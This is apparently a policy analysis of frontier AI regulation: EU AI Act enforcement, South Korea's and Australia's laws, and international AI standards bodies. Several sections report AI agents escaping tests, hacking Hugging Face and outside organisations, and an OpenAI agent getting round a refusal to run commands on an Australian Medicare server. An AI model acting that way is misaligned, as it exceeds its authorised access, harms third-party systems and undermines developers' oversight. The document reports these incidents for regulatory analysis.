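For the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with the new powers in reserve if these are not enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give the AI Office's testers access to their models and how they can defend themselves before being fined.

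The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August, three days before the date given for them in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies also received requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

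Two incidents from the summer soon made the exercise more urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to fix their problems. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

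The Commission has not gone that far. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, as Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

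By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had not imposed any fines or removed any model from sale. That is not slow for a regulator that must let companies defend themselves, but the models in a case may be obsolete before the Commission decides it. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months.

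A legal dispute over whether the Act applies could take longer still. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

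The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a cyberattack harms its victim whether or not the model was for sale. The lawyers' reading is closer to the Act's wording, because the exclusion refers to what happens before a model goes on the market, and losing control of a model does not put it on the market. A company would have more trouble relying on the exclusion if it already sold the model in Europe when the test took place. If the courts side with the lawyers, the EU will be able to regulate models sold in Europe but not tests of unreleased models that may put Europeans at risk.

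### Will the rules spread beyond Europe?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she lists five conditions for this effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere to escape them. Companies must also find it impractical to make one product for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

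The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy, and no frontier developer would readily leave that market. But the market's size gives the EU less leverage over AI developers than over carmakers. A carmaker that leaves Europe loses its customers to other carmakers, and drivers hardly suffer. Experts whose findings the European Commission published called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute" for the best ones. If one frontier developer left, European customers could switch to another, but if several left over the same rule, Europe might lose more than the developers did.

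This also makes the threat of a recall less credible, because removing Fable from sale would affect European customers much as Washington's letter did in June. The AI Office could more credibly threaten to require a particular safeguard or impose a fine, since neither would deprive anyone of the model unless the company chose to leave the EU market.

Capacity is the weaker condition. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the Commission had the expertise to enforce rules for advanced models. Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Office can also call on ENISA and a panel of 60 independent scientists. That is a respectable start, but a few dozen officials have to check the claims of companies that make several new models a year. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, civil society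 groups complained that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers say about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company had used and what its tests had found.

On paper, the EU meets the condition of political will, since few other governments have binding safety duties for frontier models. It also does well on Bradford's fourth condition in one respect, because a developer can move its headquarters or servers but not its European customers, and the Act applies to whoever sells to them. Research is easier to keep outside the Act. If the companies' lawyers are right about testing, a developer could avoid the Act for its most dangerous experiments by running them before release.

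The fifth condition matters most. A developer can choose not to offer its models in Europe, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Meta partly withdrew in September 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, though its main worry then was data protection law. OpenAI released its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to EU customers more than two months later. Blocking a country is technically simple, unlike sorting people by nationality, which Washington's June order required.

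Offering Europe a different model is much harder, because training a second frontier model for one market would be very expensive and would use chips that the developer needs elsewhere. But a company can treat Europeans differently without retraining a model. It can add a filter for European users, switch off a feature or write a document that only the AI Office reads.

Some of the EU's rules should spread more easily than others. If a developer strengthens the security of its model's weights to comply with EU rules, it also protects customers in Brazil, because they use the same weights. If it tests the model for help with biological weapons, the results are equally useful in Japan. Anyone can read the public summary of the model's training content. But a developer can apply a filter or delay a release only in the EU, and an incident report can stay there too unless the Commission shares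 it. Open-weight models are an awkward case because every country gets the same file and no regulator can recall downloaded copies.

There is little evidence so far that the Act has made a frontier developer do anything worldwide that it was not already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Code existed. xAI is a more plausible example because it published a full risk framework in August 2025, a few weeks after agreeing to sign the Code's safety chapter. But it had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit and issued a draft in February.

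Bradford describes a second form of the effect, in which other governments copy EU law. California's and New York's laws resemble the Code, but all three draw on the companies' frameworks, so the resemblance alone does not show that either state copied the EU. California's law also makes the Act's influence harder to measure, because most American frontier developers would now have to publish a framework even if they stopped selling in Europe.

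### American pressure and European delays

Washington objected to the Code from the start. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That same month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In November Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to softer digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. Most of this pressure concerned the EU's laws on social media and large platforms rather than the AI Act, but a threat to limit chip exports is especially serious for the EU because it wants the chips for its gigafactories.

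The EU delayed part of the Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The law also gave makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI another year, until August 2028. Virkkunen had earlier opposed any delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

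The delayed rules apply to thousands of European companies that build or use AI systems. Many of these companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards they needed were late. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which most concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on schedule. The Commission would have had more reason to delay those rules if it had mainly wanted to please Washington, so the delay is weak evidence that Brussels gave in to Trump.

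American pressure may affect enforcement of the AI Act more than its text. The Commission has wide discretion over when to open a case, how much to ask for and how large a fine to impose, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay reflects patience or fear. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen tensions with the United States. Opening them anyway would be better evidence of the Commission's independence than speeches about enforcing the Act in full.

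### A rule from a smaller market

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the domestic market or its users, and it sets a computing threshold for extra safety duties. Developers of models above that threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to accidents. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea, whom the science ministry can contact if the company does not respond from abroad.

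The law demands much less than the European one. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount would be negligible for an American developer, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

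South Korea had reasons to be cautious. It has about 52 million people, so a developer would lose far less by leaving South Korea than by leaving Europe. The rules also apply to South Korea's own AI companies, which it wants to grow. It also depends on the United States for its defence, and in a joint statement on trade in November 2025, the two governments agreed that South Korea's digital laws should not discriminate against American companies. With these limits, Seoul's law is unlikely to drive any developer away, but also unlikely to make one change a model. The ministry's best chance of getting more from a developer may be to ask for what the company already gives the AI Office in Brussels, such as its safety framework or test results, since sending a second copy takes almost no extra work.

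## Australia calls OpenAI to account for the Medicare breach

Australia has about 28 million people, just over half as many as South Korea, and in 2026 it had no AI safety law. That June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government in September. Ministers had no reporting rule that would let them fine the company for the delay, so they criticised it in public, asked whether it had committed a crime, and promised new laws.

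### What the agent did, and when Canberra heard

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and had given it fewer safeguards than its public models have. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent found that it could run instructions on the server through the site's public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Canberra.

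The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But the agent had treated a refusal as an obstacle to get round, and it might do the same on a system that held patients' records. By early October, OpenAI had also notified Australia about a sixth government website, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

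OpenAI found the breach around 11 August, while it was checking billions of past test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email was sent. By then, the company's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks.

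Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He was there for the UN General Assembly, where Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for global AI standards. According to the official transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the agent had opened public and non-public files, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, was helping to investigate. Albanese had already complained to Altman by phone about the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

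### Who decides when to tell the affected state

OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its choice of mailbox suggests that it also took this long because it was following the custom of security researchers, who privately tell the owner of flawed software about the problem and offer technical details. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence.

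The custom suits an outsider who has found a security flaw. In this case OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to get in, and the government needed to know what the agent had done there and what other systems it had entered. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, said officials did not clearly understand the agent's actions until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

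Australia had no equivalent of the EU's duty to report serious incidents, so OpenAI was free to handle the breach this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had been trying to devise "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". A de facto standard begins when one company decides what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon, and a foreign government learns of those decisions when the company emails it.

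OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It took about 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 30 to report it. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have heard in mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach. Earlier notice would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents while they were running. A rule requiring that would govern how a company trains and tests models in California, which is a much larger demand than requiring a report.

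Australia's own agencies could also have caught the intrusion but did not, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why. The Australian National Audit Office had already examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents, and the agency had agreed to ten recommendations. A government that cannot detect an agent on its own servers depends on the developer to report it honestly and quickly. Anthropic told parliament that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, but Canberra has no obvious way to verify this.

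### Did OpenAI break Australian law?

On the day of the announcement, Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese said the investigation would consider a referral to the police. Neither statement led to any action. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have made that report itself.

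Ministers may have expected a prosecution to fail. Australia's basic hacking offence requires that a person intended to gain access and knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked a question about medical spending, and there is no sign that any of them meant the agent to break into anything. A court cannot convict the agent itself, because it is not a person. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that claim because there has been no prosecution.

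Privacy law helped even less. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report a breach of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. The agent does not appear to have reached any personal information, and if it had, Services Australia would have had to report the breach because it held the data. OpenAI's delay was therefore probably lawful. Albanese called the delay unacceptable but did not name a rule that the company had broken.

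### The hearing in Sydney

Australia's parliament already had a joint committee on AI, with members from both main parties as well as independents. According to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, its tasks included judging whether existing laws were adequate. Australia wanted Altman to appear, but he declined and OpenAI offered Kwon instead. Parliamentary committees can summon witnesses within Australia, but they have no practical way to make an executive come from San Francisco.

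OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon apologised again at the hearing on 6 October. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he agreed that it should have. He said his colleagues had treated the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

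He promised that OpenAI would now tell affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood what happened. The company was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm if one used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. There was some evidence that these changes were working, because OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours the week before the hearing. But the hack also showed that the agents were still breaking into Australian systems three months after the Medicare breach.

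OpenAI also promised a local taskforce with independent Australian experts, and credits to help Australian bodies strengthen their cyber defences. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the taskforce would recommend policies for managing the risks of more capable agents. OpenAI would therefore help draft advice on rules for its own conduct, though Australia does not have to follow that advice.

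Kwon and Anthropic both supported a legal duty to report such incidents. This was easy to concede because reporting costs little, a law would bind their competitors too, and Kwon said he wanted "clear expectations". The companies have been less accommodating on copyright, where more money was at stake. They wanted exemptions so that they could train models on Australian books and music, and the Australian government refused.

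### The November proposals

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several, including one that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty.

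Albanese's own announcement was firmer. He said the government would legislate for mandatory protections and create a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
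- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of those models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The government has not said which companies or models the duties would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the law would start. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

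Australia would probably have written some of these rules anyway. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) had promised a set of national AI standards before the breach became known. *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (Grattan, 2026) presents the breach as strengthening an argument the prime minister was already making. The reporting duty and the possible changes to criminal law owe the most to the breach.

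The review asked officials to consider an offence of "failure to prevent" harm. It would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would need to show only that the company had been careless, which would avoid the problem of intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

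A competing recommendation is that the government explore protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. An employee who finds that an agent has broken into a ministry will hesitate to report it if the report could be used to convict the company. But generous protection could let a company escape punishment for carelessness by admitting it quickly. Neither measure can work well until Australia decides how much prompt reporting protects a company.

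Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. The late notice almost certainly would have, unless the final text exempts minor incidents. To rule on the breach itself, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable in June 2026 to run an agent without the usual safeguards on a task that involved searching the internet. The Hugging Face attack, which alerted the industry to this danger, came a month later.

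### What one mid-sized market can compel

Publicity worked fastest. OpenAI apologised within a week of Albanese's announcement, sent a senior executive within two, and changed how it notified victims. It had reason to care about Australian opinion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. But publicity in Australia doesn't fully explain OpenAI's response, since the company was also under pressure over agents that had got into American government sites. A government also can't publicise a breach it doesn't know about. Officials' messages show they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, so the company had some control over the publicity too.

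A government can write a notification deadline into its next contract with OpenAI without waiting for parliament. The deadline could cover intrusions by unreleased models as well as faults in the product the government is buying. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the government could do little more than claim damages or cancel the contract and lose the product. State governments and hospitals would need similar terms in their own contracts.

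Fines also have limits. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said it was "almost impossible to fine them enough" and wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable. Criminal liability would frighten executives more than a fine, but Australia would have to extradite anyone who stayed in California, and the American government might not agree. Convicting the company itself would be easier and would still damage its reputation.

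The strongest instrument in the November plan is the condition on operating in Australia. The proposed security duty covers development as well as deployment, so it could apply to internal tests like the one in which the Medicare breach happened. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests. An Australian regulator would still depend on OpenAI to describe them accurately. Like South Korea's science ministry, it could probably obtain documents that OpenAI could easily supply, such as incident reports. But if Australia alone demanded changes to how OpenAI trains its models, the company might find it cheaper to leave.

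Australia has already banned children under 16 from social media despite criticism from American technology companies and Washington. But it also wants AI companies to build data centres in the country, partly so that it can keep using their models if a conflict cuts off services from abroad. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that threatening executives with prison could deter these companies. If they build data centres there, the regulator should have more leverage, because a company with a large one cannot leave as easily as a company that serves Australians from overseas.

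## Smaller states in the technical standards bodies

Australia's planned law would require frontier companies to respond to new standards as the technology changes. One of the bodies that write such standards is JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where Australia's vote counts as much as that of the United States. The committee has published the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and dozens of other documents.

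### How ISO and IEC make an AI standard

The committee's members are national standards bodies, which are not always part of a government. ANSI, the American one, is a private non-profit organisation. Each country chooses to be either a participating member, which is expected to vote and contribute, or an observing member, which mainly follows the work.

Under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a new project needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them must offer experts. Those experts write a draft in a working group. The committee's members then comment on it, in several rounds if necessary, until the chair judges that they have reached a consensus. Every national body in ISO and IEC, including those outside the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on the resulting enquiry draft. If that draft passes but needs technical changes,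 the national bodies usually vote once more, for six weeks. The ballots and one round of comments take 38 weeks at their normal length, not counting the time needed to write the draft and answer objections.

A draft passes if it meets two conditions. At least two thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes, from any national body, may be against. Abstentions do not count. Neither does a vote against without technical reasons. For a committee with 36 participating members, the rule works like this:

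| Participating members' votes | Votes from other national bodies | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 for, 9 against | None | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 26 for, 10 against | None | 72% | 28% | Fails |
| 17 for, 7 against, 12 abstain | None | 71% | 29% | Fails |
| 24 for, 12 against | 12 for | 67% | 25% | Passes |

If only the committee's 36 members vote, the second condition is harder to meet, and ten votes against can stop a standard. If 12 members don't vote, seven votes against are enough. But if 12 countries from outside the committee vote in favour, the opponents need 13. Small states can therefore block a standard if enough of them vote against it together and raise technical objections.

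Smaller states can use their votes only to block a text. If ten countries defeat a standard based on a company's product, customers can go on using the product. Microsoft's customers saved files in Office Open XML, the format of modern Word and Excel files, throughout its review by ISO and IEC. The national bodies rejected it as a standard in September 2007. After a meeting to address their comments, they had 30 days to change their votes, and the standard passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

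### Who writes the drafts

By the time a country votes on a standard, others have usually settled most of the wording. Whoever proposes a project is expected to bring a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates the project leader. The chair decides whether an objection has enough support to hold up the text, and under the directives even sustained opposition is not a veto. A country that sends nobody to the working group can still comment later, and the committee has to respond, but the country will then be asking to change a compromise that others spent months reaching.

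Membership of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has broadened. An early list from the committee has 22 participating members, none from Africa or Latin America. By September 2025 there were 49, plus 26 observers, and developing countries made up about a third of the membership, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The plan counts more than 800 experts but does not break them down by country. Who runs the groups and edits the drafts is a better guide to influence than membership. The table combines the 19 posts in the business plan with 11 editorships from 2020, the most recent ones listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's history of the committee (2024).

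| Country | Committee and working-group posts, 2025 | Project editorships, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 0 |
| Ireland | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 |
| Britain | 2 | 4 |
| France | 1 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Australia, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | 0 |

Twelve countries account for all of these positions. South Africa is the only African country among them, and none are in Latin America. The American posts include the two most important, the chair and the secretariat, which ANSI provides. According to ISO, Wael William Diab has chaired the committee since it began and will do so until the end of 2027. Officers are supposed to set aside their nationality, and editors must follow the group's instructions, so a post does not amount to a vote. But an editor sees every comment and proposes the wording that the others react to.

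Ireland has about five million people but holds as many posts as the United States. Three people fill its four posts. No rule reserves these jobs for large countries. A country needs a few specialists in the subject and an employer or ministry willing to pay for years of meetings. This costs much less than a data centre, but it is still a lot to ask of a standards office with a small staff that also has to cover food, cement and electrical plugs.

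Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli offer the best-known explanation of who wins in these bodies. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they argue that private standard-setting is a political contest, because a company whose existing products don't fit the new international standard has to pay to change them, and that the winners tend to come from countries whose domestic institutions fit the international one. ISO and IEC accept one member per country. European countries mostly have a single national body that gathers the views of industry early and presents one position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American companies often hear about a proposal too late to change it. Büthe and Mattli found that the Americans had the advantage in accounting rules, where they had one strong national standard-setter and the Europeans did not.

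The 2020 editorships fit this theory well, since Europeans held eight of the 11 and Americans held none. The American chair and secretariat fit it less well. The theory is fairly encouraging for a smaller state, because organising a country's experts is easier than acquiring a large AI industry. But it is weak here because it explains only who wins inside the committee. An American developer that does badly there may not mind much if its customers already use its own method.

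### What makes a voluntary standard matter

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard. It acquires force when a law, a trade agreement or a customer refers to it.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a regulation has such an aim and follows the standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise. This presumption can protect a small state. If South Korea based its safety rules for AI-controlled robots on an ISO standard, the United States would find it harder to call them a disguised attack on American companies.

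An international standard can also help a small state challenge a larger power's rules. The EU once allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which exports a different species, pointed to an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU changed its rule the following year.

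The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is harder to apply to frontier AI than to fish because it covers goods. Someone in Lima who uses an American model over the internet is probably buying a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are weaker. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The rules can also work against a country that took no part in writing a standard, since it may still have to explain why its own law departs from it.

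A simpler option for smaller states is to use the standards in procurement. A health ministry can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification from anyone who wants to sell it an AI system, without passing a law or naming a company. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the auditors published in 2025, should make it harder to get certified by an auditor who knows nothing about AI.

The European Union gives standards the most legal weight. When the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets those duties. Under the AI Act, this applies so far to high-risk uses such as hiring. The Code of Practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models until they have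 a standard.

### Europe's standards arrive late

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was assigned to write the AI Act's standards. The standards were due by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith, who also leads an SC 42 group on testing. He blames the delay partly on the size of the task and partly on quarrels among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

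Europe could not simply adopt the international standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that they mostly dealt with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people affected. A Brazilian firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gets no presumption of conformity in Europe, and Brazil has no vote in JTC 21. Britain has a vote because its standards body stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. In return, that body must adopt European standards as British ones.

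In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If members backed a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee would publish it without the usual formal vote and keep their comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The bodies also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller drafting group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Small delegations had the most to lose, because a country with one expert can rarely follow every working group and depends on the later stages to get mistakes corrected.

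The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, describes the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's quality management article, Article 17. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come when CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The risk management draft had gone to members for enquiry only in May. A fact sheet on the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in preparation, but several of those published are background reports.

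Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply ten weeks before any standard had legal effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the "delayed preparation of standards" and the slow creation of national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A technical committee running a year late thus helped to postpone a law that an elected parliament had passed.

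This makes the committee's membership a political question. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, calculated in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. In November 2026, after an inquiry into the committee's transparency and mix of experts, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies have much of the expertise, and a committee without them would write standards nobody could apply. But a trade union or a small country's regulator cannot easily object to a compromise if it cannot find out who proposed it.

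### The International Telecommunication Union

Many developing countries prefer to work on AI standards in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Almost every country is a member, and each has one vote. Companies can join and contribute drafts, but they cannot vote. Telecoms ministries in countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh already send people to ITU meetings. The ITU also runs training for countries with few specialists and publishes its standards for free, whereas ISO sells most of its own.

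Much of the ITU's AI work has been close to its usual business, such as a 2019 standard on using machine learning to run mobile networks. In October 2024 its standards assembly, meeting in Delhi, adopted its first resolution on AI. The ITU competes with SC 42 on some work, but it is also one of the committee's liaison organisations, so it can propose projects and send experts but not vote.

China has put a lot of effort into the ITU. *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (Financial Times, 2019) reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It added that developing countries often turn ITU standards into policy because they lack the resources to write their own. A Chinese company whose method becomes the standard has an advantage when those countries buy cameras. Also in 2019, Huawei and its Chinese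 partners proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, which Western governments opposed and the ITU did not adopt.

The United States prefers bodies led by companies and engineers, and it has long resisted giving the ITU a larger role in the internet. But it campaigned successfully for an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to become the ITU's secretary-general, and she took over from China's Houlin Zhao in 2023. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that international bodies, including the ITU, had proposed burdensome AI rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It told American officials to push for a lighter approach in those bodies.

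This rivalry gives developing countries some advantages, because both sides want their votes. But those votes have less influence than they appear to, because ITU members adopt most standards by consensus, after Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Western companies have done most of the technical work. Developing countries therefore face much the same problem as in SC 42 over who submits the draft. The leading American AI companies also have little need for the ITU, and a standard that OpenAI and Anthropic ignored would not change how their models behave in a country such as Kenya.

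### A protocol that nobody voted on

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Before that, a developer who wanted an assistant to read a calendar or search a database usually had to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and service. Ten assistants and 100 services could need up to 1,000 connectors. With MCP, the calendar's owner writes one "server", a program that lists the actions a model may request, and any assistant that follows the protocol can use it. Ten assistants and 100 services then need 110 pieces of software, one for each.

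Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol for anyone to use. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would follow. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic's announcement, reported more than 10,000 active public servers. The donation came 13 months after the protocol was published. ISO and IEC allow a project 36 months to reach its final vote before they cancel it, with a possible extension of another year.

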